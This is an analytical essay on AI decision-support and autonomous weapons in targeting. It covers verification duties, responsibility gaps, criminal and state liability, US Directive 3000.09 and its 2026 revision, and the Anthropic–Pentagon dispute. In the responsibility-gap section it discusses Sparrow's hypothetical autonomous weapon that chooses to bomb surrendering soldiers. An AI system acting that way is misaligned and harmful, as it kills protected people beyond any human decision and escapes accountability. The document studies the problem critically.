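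A yes could be enough to justify firing at an incoming missile, because the crew has almost no time to check further and the enemy caused the time pressure. A missile has nobody aboard and no normal civilian use, so if the label is right, the interceptor will probably harm no one unless debris falls on a boat or a nearby town. But the object could be an aircraft, as it was when Patriot batteries shot down friendly pilots. The crew therefore needs a classifier whose test record covers low-flying aircraft as well as missiles, and settings that limit automatic fire to tracks an airliner couldn't produce. An object ten metres above the water is very unlikely to be an airliner, but one at 3,000 metres might be, so the crew should need more evidence than the classifier's yes before firing at it.

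The second case involves a man in a city apartment. Software has scored the city's residents and marked him as a fighter, and a second program has detected that his phone has arrived home. His neighbours are asleep in the same building. He isn't attacking anyone, and a strike could wait until the next day.

The rules on doubt now apply to both the man and his home. If he is a civilian, he loses his protection only while he takes a direct part in hostilities, so an old link to a fighter wouldn't be enough to remove it. Wolf notes that finding a person this way requires two identifications, one that he is a target and another that he is the person in the apartment. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right only 81% of the time, so 19 of every 100 such strikes would be directed at a man who isn't a fighter or at a place where the intended man isn't.

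An analyst with a day to spare could check who uses the phone, read the intercepted messages and watch the entrance. Because these checks are feasible, striking on the system's yes alone would breach the duty to verify, even if the man later proved to be a fighter. Criminal liability for that breach is a separate question. The man could disappear during the checks, but losing track of one suspected junior fighter is a much less serious military loss than losing a ship, and the risk of losing him doesn't remove any doubt about who he is.

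Even if the checks confirm that he is a fighter, the attack could be unlawful. The attackers would have to consider using a smaller weapon or striking when he is away from the building, and then weigh the expected deaths among his neighbours against the advantage of killing him. Wolf observes that attacking people at home appears to maximise the harm to others.

Autonomous weapons can make identification and proportionality harder to judge, because the person who activates the weapon may not know when or where it will strike. The Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* gives the example of a loitering munition, which circles while it searches for a target and may attack hours or days after launch, miles from where it started. A commander who launches one towards an apartment block can't know at launch who will be inside when it strikes.

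### When every target is lawful

All these rules apply to one attack at a time, so an armed force could verify every target, keep every strike proportionate and still cause enormous destruction. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, another Israeli law scholar, make this argument in *Military AI and the Specter of the Limitless War*, which appears in International Law Studies' *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026). They see a risk to what they call the principle of restraint. Moral scruples, practical concerns and a lack of capacity have usually kept destruction well below what the law allows, but software that finds targets quickly removes much of the limit on capacity.

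Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that produces 100 targets a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day. If each strike were expected to kill two civilians, and this were proportionate in every case, attacking every target would kill 200 civilians a year under the human-led process and 36,500 under the AI system. Article 57 doesn't require anyone to add up these deaths and judge whether the total is excessive. This argument doesn't depend on the software making mistakes, so better explanations or more careful reviewers wouldn't answer it.

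Shany and Shereshevsky consider several responses, including building restraint into the software. Another would tighten the proportionality rule for strikes that use decision-support systems. The law could presume such a strike illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold, or allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky admits that "high-value target" would be hard to define. A tighter rule could also backfire by encouraging defenders to place more fighters and equipment among civilians, where the stricter limit would protect them.

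A fixed threshold could become another casualty cut-off value, and officers might treat every strike below it as permitted. Lawyers would also have to decide when a strike "uses" such a system. If software found a target last year and analysts have studied it ever since, the armed force and its critics could plausibly disagree about whether the strike counts. A force might also avoid the stricter rule by going back to a manual process that misidentifies more civilians. A limit on total civilian harm, whatever tools a force used, would avoid these problems of definition but would be a much larger change to the law.

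Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, extend their concern about restraint to autonomous weapons, which they oppose even if the weapons follow the rules of war better than people do. Their shorter essay, *Autonomous weapons and the significance of choosing not to use force*, emphasises the choice to hold fire. A soldier may decide not to shoot an enemy who is bathing in a river, although the law allows it. A weapon that attacks whenever its classifier outputs yes has no equivalent of that decision unless somebody programs one. Some soldiers use this freedom cruelly or not at all, so how much is lost by using such a weapon depends on how often people do hold back. An officer who reviews a machine's recommendations keeps this freedom only if commanders let the officer reject a correctly identified, lawful target.

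## Who answers for a wrong decision

Even an armed force that tries to follow the law will sometimes kill the wrong person. If opaque software helped choose the target, it can be hard to tell who should answer for the death. Suppose the software marks a man in a city as a fighter, when he is a plumber who recently took over a fighter's old phone number. An operator sees his name and the word "yes" and approves a strike that kills him.

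The operator had no part in producing the software's "yes". A company trained the software, and a defence ministry bought it after reading one test report. A commander then lowered the threshold for a "yes" to get more targets and ordered each operator to approve 50 per shift.

Answering for the death could mean going to prison, losing a command, paying compensation or explaining to the plumber's family why he died. Someone may have to answer in one of these ways but not the others.

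### What each of them knew, controlled and owed

The operator knew almost nothing about the plumber and couldn't distinguish the system's yes for him from the other 49. Refusing was possible, but the quota made it difficult, and refusing at random would not have made the remaining strikes more accurate. The duty to verify targets covers people who decide on attacks, so the operator at least had a duty to object that the screen gave no way to check them. The operator deserves more blame if the phone records were two clicks away, and less if colleagues who objected had been punished for it.

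The commander knew nothing about the plumber either, but controlled the threshold and the pace, and could have found out how many mistakes they would lead to. If one in ten yes answers was wrong at the new threshold, 50 approvals would include about five mistakes. A commander who never had the error rate measured would not have known this, but would be responsible for not knowing. The commander owed civilians every feasible precaution, including slower approvals for targets that could wait.

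The company's engineers knew whether their training data included phones that had changed hands. They controlled the data and the screen's design, but not the threshold or the quota. They owed the ministry an honest account of the errors they had found and the conditions they had not tested. Contrario ICL's *Code of War* (2026), a blog post on AI firms and international criminal law, points out that privately designed systems influence targeting before anyone makes the final decision.

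The ministry's buyers knew only what was in the test report, but they could have demanded a trial in a similar city and a screen that showed the evidence. They owed that care to the soldiers who would use the software as well as to civilians. By the time of the strike, the officials who handled the purchase may have moved to other jobs, and possibly no single official made the whole decision.

The state had authority over the operator, the commander and the buyers, so it could have made sure that whoever set the threshold had read the test results and knew how many reviewers were available. It had a duty to the plumber to ensure that its forces acted lawfully, and it must investigate if there are signs that they broke the law.

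### The argument for a responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which nobody can fairly hold any person responsible. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued in 2004 that machines that learn would produce more and more of these harms. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it and knew the relevant facts.
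2. Nobody can control or foresee what a learning machine will do in a particular case.
3. Nobody is therefore responsible for the harm that the machine does in that case.

Matthias explains that the instructions for an ordinary product transfer control from the maker to the user. Someone who burns down a house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes. But no manual can list everything a learning machine will do. Matthias imagines a lift system that learns from the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The maker might be able to prove that the lifts will eventually perform well on average, but could not have predicted that wait.

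In *Killer robots*, the philosopher Sparrow (2007) applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers could not predict that choice, the commander did not make it, and nobody can punish a machine that can't suffer. Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone to be answerable for each death, partly because the relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He concludes that it would be wrong to use a weapon that typically makes this impossible.

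Human approval doesn't necessarily settle who is responsible for a wrong decision. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose screen shows icons that software has already labelled as friend or foe. If a label is wrong and the pilot fires, it is unclear whether the pilot is responsible. The operator who approved the strike on the plumber was in much the same position.

The second premise is weaker for this kind of software than for the machines Matthias and Sparrow mainly had in mind. Most of Matthias's examples keep learning while people use them. A classifier with fixed weights always gives the same answer to the same input, so engineers can test it and estimate how often it will be wrong. Sparrow's bomber acts for its own reasons, whereas a classifier only computes a score. Sparrow accepts that using a merely unpredictable weapon may be much like firing long-range artillery, where the commander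 remains responsible for shells that land off target.

Matthias replies that statistics do not settle responsibility, because knowing that 97% of lifts work well doesn't let anyone predict or prevent a particular failure. But people often answer for the risks they take even when they don't know who will be harmed. A driver who speeds past a school can't foresee which child will step into the road, but that doesn't excuse the driver. Similarly, the commander who lowered the threshold could foresee deaths like the plumber's without having heard of him.

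### Accepting a known risk

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, answer Sparrow by comparing autonomous weapons with child soldiers. A child may not be fully responsible for a killing, but the adults who armed the child are, because they gave a weapon to someone who lacked the competence to use it. Simpson and Müller argue that, for the same reason, people who deploy a nearly autonomous weapon are responsible for its unjust killings.

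They also describe how engineers divide responsibility for ordinary accidents. A bridge has a tolerance level, the degree of reliability it must meet given its cost, its value and the harm if it fails. If a bridge with a five-tonne limit collapses under a seven-tonne lorry, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is responsible, and probably the inspector too. If it falls in a flood that comes once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame.

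A single failure doesn't always show whether a product is within tolerance. If one patient hallucinates after taking the malaria drug mefloquine, someone has to count how many other patients did before anyone can tell whether the drug is worse than it should be. Simpson and Müller think that even if the rate is acceptable, the company is responsible for selling a drug it knew could cause hallucinations, though it may not deserve blame. They therefore describe the gap that Sparrow sees in responsibility as a gap in blame.

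The plumber's death could fall into that gap if the software made no more errors than a careful regulator had allowed. But the comparison with medicine also raises a problem of fairness, because mefloquine patients risk side effects to avoid malaria, while the plumber was put at risk so that someone else's army could find targets faster. Simpson and Müller think the main moral question is whether a weapon redistributes risk fairly, and they conclude that governments have a duty to regulate its design. Civilians get little of that protection when a commander alone decides how many errors to tolerate, under pressure for more targets.

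Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already provides a way to share responsibility. This works better if each person answers fully for their own decision. The commander would answer for the quota, and the buyers for accepting a single test report. Dividing the blame among them works badly, because five people with a fifth each might all escape serious consequences.

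Wood (2026) argues in *Ethics and Information Technology* that control before deployment can be enough even if nobody supervises the attack. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites, or use it at night when farmers are unlikely to be driving heavy machinery. The commander can also limit its range and running time, require several sensors to agree, and set the confidence level required to fire. If it still hits a bulldozer, the commander knowingly took that risk and remains responsible.

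Wood limits this argument to cases where the people deploying the weapon act in good faith and understand it well enough to foresee roughly what it will do. The argument also excludes weapons that continue to learn in the field. Devitt (2023) similarly proposes in *Meaningful human command* that armed forces write control directives before they deploy an autonomous system. A signed directive could later show who accepted which risk.

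Wood is more worried about decision-support software, because the recommendation comes first and people may defer to it. Wood calls this "will-offloading", as opposed to "will-extending", where a person decides what to do and uses a machine to do it. On this view, the operator who approved the strike may have had less control than a commander who launches a well-understood autonomous weapon within strict limits, even though only the operator was "in the loop". In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, makes the related criticism that focusing on the loop leads people to ignore the human decisions made earlier.

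Wood considers the objection that decision-support software also carries out someone's will, that of the officer who set its parameters. Wood answers that whoever deploys an autonomous weapon has to think through the whole attack beforehand, whereas people enter a decision-support process only after the software has made its recommendation. That describes the operator well, but the commander had time to think about errors before changing the threshold. Failing to do so is a reason to blame the commander and does not show a gap in responsibility.

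### What would make the death a crime

Moral responsibility isn't enough for a conviction. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. Article 30 generally requires both intent and knowledge. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that this excludes recklessness, which means foreseeing possible harm and accepting the risk. The court confirmed this reading in the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader.

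The operator honestly believed the plumber was a fighter, so the operator probably did not intend to attack a civilian, however careless the belief was. If the operator had known the plumber was a civilian and approved the strike anyway, the system's yes would be no defence.

The commander's case is harder. If each yes has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, 50 approvals have about a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9^50) of including at least one mistake. A prosecutor could argue that the commander was almost certain that civilians would die. The defence could reply that the commander wanted to target only fighters and that each person on the list probably was one. Article 30 contains no rule on whether near certainty about a list counts as knowledge about a person on it.

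A commander who knew the system's error rate and accepted it would be easier to convict if recklessness were enough. It may be enough under Additional Protocol I, which makes certain unlawful attacks crimes if they are committed wilfully. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia read "wilfully" as including recklessness in its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić. But the Protocol is stricter in another respect. *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Opinio Juris, 2022) notes that the Protocol requires the attack to cause death or serious injury, while the Rome Statute punishes the attack itself.

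According to the Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, the legal researcher Marta Bo found that even a lower standard, based on accepting a risk, would often not be met. One reason is that working with autonomous systems changes what people perceive. An operator who has seen hundreds of apparently good recommendations may not think about the chance that the next one is wrong, in which case they haven't accepted that risk.

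Command responsibility covers commanders who fail to prevent or punish crimes by forces under their control. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander can be guilty without having known about the crimes, if they should have known in the circumstances. This could cover a commander who never checked the system's error rate, but only if a subordinate committed a crime. If the operator made an honest mistake, there was no crime for the commander to prevent, because software can't commit one.

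Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, want courts to adapt command responsibility and accessory liability, which covers people who help others commit crimes. They prefer this to strict liability, under which a court can convict without proof of fault. Strict liability would make convictions easier, but it would treat a commander who tested the software thoroughly the same as one who ignored every warning. Engineers would be hard to convict even as accessories if they knew nothing about how the army was using their product.

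People's legal position can change once they learn of a system's first mistake. In the Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime*, Bo gives the example of a weapon programmed to attack tanks that targets a bus full of civilians. Someone who sees this and could stop it is no longer making an honest mistake about the target. According to Opinio Juris, whether failing to act is itself a war crime depends partly on whether the legal system treats omissions like acts. Similarly, if an analyst reports that reassigned phone numbers are producing wrong yes answers and the commander changes nothing, the next death from that error is much harder to call an accident.

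The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who defends autonomous weapons, argues that mistakes by human soldiers leave the same accountability gap. An officer who honestly misreads a photograph, for example, commits no war crime. Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, disputes that such gaps are unavoidable. Heller is right that software didn't create the problem, but software can make it larger, because a badly chosen threshold can repeat across a city the kind of mistake an officer might make in one strike.

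### When only the state is liable

States can be liable even when no individual has committed a crime. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and requires it to pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. Nobody has to prove that a particular soldier intended to kill a civilian. Even if the operator, the commander and the buyers all acted honestly, the state could have breached its duty to verify targets by organising approvals so that no one had time to check.

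A civilian's death doesn't by itself prove that the state broke the law. If its forces took every feasible precaution and still had good reason to think the victim was a fighter, the state may not have broken the law or owe the family compensation. Governments sometimes pay in such cases without admitting fault.

*Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* observes that much of the debate has focused on convicting individuals. Holding the state liable avoids many of the difficulties with intent, but it is often hard to do. International courts generally need a state's consent to hear a case against it, and the plumber's family would usually depend on another government to bring one. Compensation also comes from public funds, so the commander who set the quota might pay nothing and keep the job.

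### The moral crumple zone

The opposite of a responsibility gap is too much blame for one person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a complex automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame for an outcome they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish's examples include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

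Sparrow describes a similar danger in a passage quoted in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017), warning that blaming the officer who orders a weapon's use could mean blaming them for "actions over which they had no control". In the plumber's case, the operator is even easier to blame, because their name is on the approval, while the quota may appear only in a staff email. The army could discipline the operator, announce more training and leave the threshold unchanged.

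Blaming an operator is sometimes fair. The crew of the USS Vincennes misread accurate data before shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. But a report that covered only their mistakes would have missed the standing order to label every aircraft from Iran an assumed enemy. After a Patriot crew shot down a Tornado in 2003, the British inquiry looked well beyond the crew. Investigators can ask whether another competent person with the same screen, time and orders would probably have made the same decision. If so, replacing the operator won't prevent further deaths.

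Organisations can also blame the software, which nobody can punish. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots welcomed draft wording at UN talks that rules out transferring responsibility to machines. That wording protects victims only if investigators can identify the people whose decisions affected the outcome.

### The records an investigation would need

To work out who knew and controlled what, investigators would need records from before, during and after the strike.

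| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Inputs, with their dates and sources | Whether the software used old data or data about someone else |
| Model version and settings | Whether engineers can reproduce the yes |
| Score and threshold, and who set the threshold | How close the decision was, and who accepted the risk |
| The display as the operator saw it | Whether the operator could have noticed the mistake |
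| Time spent on the case and on others that shift | Whether there was a real chance to check |
| The reviewer's reason for approving | What the reviewer believed about the target |
| Later corrections and warnings | When people learned of the error and what they did |

With the original inputs and model version, engineers could rerun the plumber's case without the phone number's earlier history and see whether the yes became a no. If the company had updated the software since the strike without keeping the old version, the test might show only that the new version works. The operator's reason is useful only if they wrote it at the time and had to think about it. Finding the same sentence in all 50 files would suggest that the operator hadn't considered each case individually, and would reveal little about the plumber.

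Investigators also need records of the other approvals, because one wrong strike can't show whether the error rate was one in ten or one in 1,000. That rate matters a great deal when judging the commander.

Records of a strike, if they exist, can show who chose the threshold, what evidence was available and how long the operator looked at it. They may not explain why the model's weights produced a particular score, but these facts usually matter more for assigning responsibility than a full explanation of the model. An opinion article in Responsible Statecraft therefore goes too far, if such records exist, when it argues that algorithmic targeting makes the basis for a strike unknowable to commanders, lawyers and courts.

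Secrecy can keep investigators from getting the records. Many details of military systems are classified, and Wood and colleagues had to infer how some of the systems probably work. To divide responsibility between the company and the ministry, investigators need to know what the supplier promised and which failures it disclosed, but a classified contract could hide both. If the supplier keeps the logs, even military investigators may depend on its cooperation. A ministry could reduce this problem by requiring the supplier to preserve the records and give cleared investigators access. Judges could examine sensitive parts in private, although the plumber's family would then have to trust findings they couldn't check.

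The Vincennes inquiry had some of these records. Without the ship's recordings of the airliner's altitude, investigators would have had to rely on what a frightened crew remembered.

The inquiry into the 2026 strike on the school in Minab has produced much less public evidence. Investigators interviewed service members who took part in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, the Associated Press reported that outsiders still had no complete list of the dead and did not know how many munitions had hit the school. President Trump said he had not read the Pentagon's report and had seen nothing to make him believe the United States was responsible. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026).

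Some of the findings have since reached the press. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article, summarizes a Bloomberg report based on accounts from officials involved in the unreleased review. They said outdated satellite imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike. The newsletter's headline goes further than the officials did, because it mentions only AI. The summary doesn't show what any software recommended, what its users saw or how long they spent checking it, so it doesn't establish how much AI contributed.

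Records of the database warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed could matter even more in assigning blame. Albergotti reported that reviewers who had only outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. That could be true despite the warnings if the reviewers never received them. A log of who received each warning and who decided to bypass it would help distinguish people who made an honest mistake from those who knowingly took the risk.

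## National rules and the meaning of human judgment

Investigators need a written record to find out who set a threshold, and operators need to see the evidence behind a yes on screen to examine it. The law of war is too general to require either, so these duties have to come from the rules that governments set for their own forces. The American, British and NATO rules all use the word "appropriate" to describe how much a human must do.

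### What the American directive requires

The United States has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The current public version is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It applies to autonomous weapons and to semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

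A weapon can meet this requirement if it lets people exercise judgment, whether or not they do so before each shot. In a 2018 white paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term and said the right level could differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, human judgment includes determining that the weapon will be used with care and in line with the law of war. A commander can determine this hours before the weapon finds a target. The directive may therefore require no more judgment than choosing the area, time and type of target for a loitering munition.

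Officials sometimes make the policy sound stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an unnamed defence official cites the directive for the claim that "a human operator has always been in the loop", but it contains no such requirement. The official may have meant only that a person is always responsible, since the same statement places responsibility on the operator and the chain of command. But taken literally, the statement suggests that American policy forbids weapons that the directive has a procedure for approving.

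The 2023 version also requires, where appropriate, that a weapon's technology and data be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". This requirement concerns the technology and its data, not each output. Engineers could perhaps meet it for an opaque yes-or-no system by documenting the network's design and training images, even if they couldn't explain why one truck scored 0.88. The "relevant personnel" need not include the operator. How much transparency is appropriate depends on the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, so officials could demand more for a missile than for a radio jammer.

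Separate rules cover the operator's screen. It must be readily understandable to trained operators, give transparent feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A screen could meet all these requirements and still show an unexplained "yes". However, the rules are meant to let operators make informed decisions about engaging targets, and a strict official could cite that stated purpose to require that the screen also show the evidence. A more lenient official could approve the screen without it.

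The testing rules are more demanding. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and test it again after changing the software. The armed service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that require more tests. These rules could prevent many mistakes, given how badly the radar classifier that Shaya tested performed in new scenes. A unit that moved a launcher detector from desert to woodland would have good reason to test it before using it there.

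The directive doesn't set a maximum error rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and leaves officials to set minimum standards of reliability. A rate that is acceptable for one use may not be for another. One wrong engagement in 1,000 might be tolerable for a ship's gun that fires at ten missiles a year. Software with the same error rate that proposed 50 targets a day would lead to about 18 wrong attacks a year if forces attacked every target.

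### Senior review and its exemptions

Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before a unit receives it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

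At the development stage, these officials verify that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also need test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they must verify that the interface, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate judgment. This requirement may be the directive's best protection against a nominal human role, because a demonstration could show whether operators notice mistakes. However, the directive doesn't require the demonstration to test this, so a weaker one, showing only that operators can find the stop button, might also pass.

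A weapon needs a new review if the algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

The largest exemption from senior review covers semi-autonomous weapons. Supervised weapons that attack equipment to defend crewed ships and bases, or deployed uncrewed vehicles, are also exempt, as are weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's testing and design rules. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify it of any waiver and to report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

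Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the new version had turned a vague review process into a clear procedure, with a flowchart and a working group to help officials through it, but imposed no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the policy had not changed radically and called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Both assessments can be right, because a clear procedure helps officials apply even a weak standard consistently.

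### Whether the rules cover software that only advises

Whether the directive covers a yes-or-no adviser depends largely on whether the adviser is part of a weapon. The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, but its definition of semi-autonomous weapons includes weapon systems that use autonomy to identify possible targets, bring them to an operator's attention or rank them.

If an armed drone carries a classifier that marks trucks as launchers, and its operator chooses which ones to attack, the directive applies because the classifier is part of a semi-autonomous weapon. The same classifier could instead run on a computer at headquarters and send its results to an officer, who passes coordinates to an artillery unit. The most natural reading is that this software is not a weapon and the directive doesn't apply, even though the classifier, its errors and the people at risk could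 all be the same.

| System | Does the directive apply? | Does it require senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition that finds and attacks radars by itself | Yes | Yes, before development and before fielding |
| Ship's gun that fires automatically at missiles while an operator supervises | Yes | No |
| Armed drone that marks launchers for an operator to select | Yes | No |
| Headquarters software that marks buildings or people as targets | Probably not | No |

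The last row is uncertain because the directive relies on the Pentagon dictionary's definition of "weapon system", which includes the related equipment a weapon needs to be self-sufficient. A lawyer could argue that software counts as related equipment if it sends targets straight to a launcher. Maven, for example, can send a user's decision directly to a weapon system. The argument is weaker for a program that only produces a list for analysts to study.

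Even if the directive covers an adviser, senior officials may never examine how people use it. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if the operator keeps control over the decision to select targets, but the directive doesn't specify what the operator must know to have that control. Suppose software proposes a man as a target and an officer approves him after 20 seconds. The software has done nearly all the work of identifying him, but the officer's click could be enough to exempt the weapon from the senior review, in which officials would have had to verify that the officer could exercise judgment. Some protection remains, because the armed services must still train operators of semi-autonomous weapons and certify that they can exercise appropriate judgment.

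Software outside the directive is still subject to the law of war and the AI principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020. One principle calls for relevant personnel to have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, a phrase that the people who buy the software have to turn into a specification.

Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined how much help those buyers get. They traced two hypothetical programmes, one for AI and one for conventional software, through the planning stage of the Pentagon's main route for buying software. For each document or decision required of staff, they checked whether official guidance gave explicit, partial or no support for the needs of an AI system.

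The guidance consistently covered cybersecurity and building software in modules. It gave weak or no direction on managing training data, tracing a model's history, deciding when to retrain it or handling a gradual loss of accuracy. Controls for human oversight were scattered across supplementary documents rather than built into the documents programme staff must produce. Lugo and Davis conclude that each office must interpret the guidance for itself, which leads to inconsistency. They recommend a dedicated branch of the buying process for AI and changes to the standard documents.

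Their invented programme can't show what happens in real purchases, where an experienced team may fill these gaps itself. But their list of the principal documents for software buyers omits Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's best-known rule on human judgment, so a team buying a targeting adviser could follow the list without consulting the directive. The sums involved are large, with the Pentagon requesting $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI for the 2026 budget year.

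### The revision ordered in June 2026

In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The order, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary) to make the directive consistent with a policy of faster adoption. The memorandum also replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on AI and national security.

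Under that policy, AI systems must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Robustness includes maintaining performance outside the intended operating conditions, which would be very hard for a classifier that fails in unfamiliar terrain. Controllability means being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it when necessary. Neither the four qualities nor their definitions require a system to explain its outputs, so a well-tested system that gave only yes-or-no answers could satisfy all of them.

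The memorandum also orders standard methods for testing AI and a training curriculum that covers its limitations. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This could stop a supplier from quietly changing a classifier after the tests that justified its use, but slow approval could delay an urgent correction.

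The 90 days ended no later than 28 September. On 27 September, China's Xinhua news agency, summarising Washington Post reporting, wrote that the US government had not yet released a new version (Tan, 2026, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*). No published revision had come to light by early December. The Pentagon could have completed one without publishing it, and the law gives it 30 days to notify the defence committees in Congress of any change.

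Until a new text appears, nobody outside government can compare its wording with the 2023 version. The most informative changes would be to the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", the requirement to demonstrate that judgment before fielding, and the rule on transparent and explainable technology. There is some reason to expect looser wording, since Tan also relays that American diplomats helped remove a requirement for human review of AI-identified targets from a UN draft in September. But a government may resist an international rule that it is willing to keep at home.

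The Pentagon is setting up a command to speed the adoption of drones and other autonomous systems. A memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's initial operations (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Its planners will have to decide on equipment and training while the policy on human judgment is being revised.

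### Proposals in Congress

Congress could write a requirement for human judgment into law, which would stop the Pentagon from removing it by reissuing a directive. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill for the 2027 budget year with rules on autonomous weapons and military AI. These rules emphasise human judgment and ultimate human responsibility, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The committee also largely endorsed the Pentagon's adoption of lethal autonomous weapons and urged it to "maximize uses" of the technology.

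Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to a defense bill meant to ensure that humans keep authority over the lethal use of force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). Committee approval doesn't make the provision law, because both chambers have to agree on a final bill and the president has to sign it.

Authority and responsibility are also of little use to an officer who has no evidence to tell a fighter from a civilian. According to Oliverio, critics warned at a congressional hearing in September that AI targeting could move faster than humans can authenticate it. A law that required an officer's approval without guaranteeing time or evidence for the decision wouldn't address that concern.

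### Anthropic and "all lawful purposes"

The American government has also been in dispute with a supplier over who may set limits on military AI. Anthropic, whose language model Claude was part of Maven, refused to let the Pentagon use its products for two purposes. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) identifies these as fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of US citizens. The Pentagon wanted access for "all lawful purposes" and rejected the limits on 27 February 2026, the day before the war with Iran began.

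Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was conditional. According to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, an article from the Canadian think tank CIGI, the company would maintain its refusal until its models could ensure that such weapons wouldn't misfire on civilians or friendly soldiers. The objection was partly about reliability, which a developer may understand better than its customer. Anthropic's position resembles a weapons review that approves a system only for conditions in which it has proved reliable.

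The government bases its case on accountability and supply. The June memorandum describes a chain of command that runs from the democratic process through civilian and military leaders to the troops. A company is not part of that chain, and voters can't remove its executives. The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system that forces depend on or prevent its use. It directs agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year.

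This argument is strongest against a supplier that could switch off its software in the middle of an operation. It is weaker against one that states its limits before a sale, because the buyer can then choose another supplier. The Pentagon, for example, reached an agreement with OpenAI the same day it blacklisted Anthropic.

Human Rights Watch sees the Pentagon's decision as a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. The decision alone doesn't show this, since a ministry might reject a supplier's veto and still keep strict rules of its own. How strict the Pentagon's rules are depends on its directive, which doesn't use the term "fully autonomous" and permits autonomous weapons that pass review. Just Security notes that "autonomous weapons" has no agreed definition, which would make a contract limit based on that phrase hard to enforce.

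Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also tried to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would have required military contractors to stop doing business with the company. Anthropic sued in California in March. Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction that month and called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", meaning punishment for constitutionally protected speech. In August, she ruled that the blacklisting was illegal.

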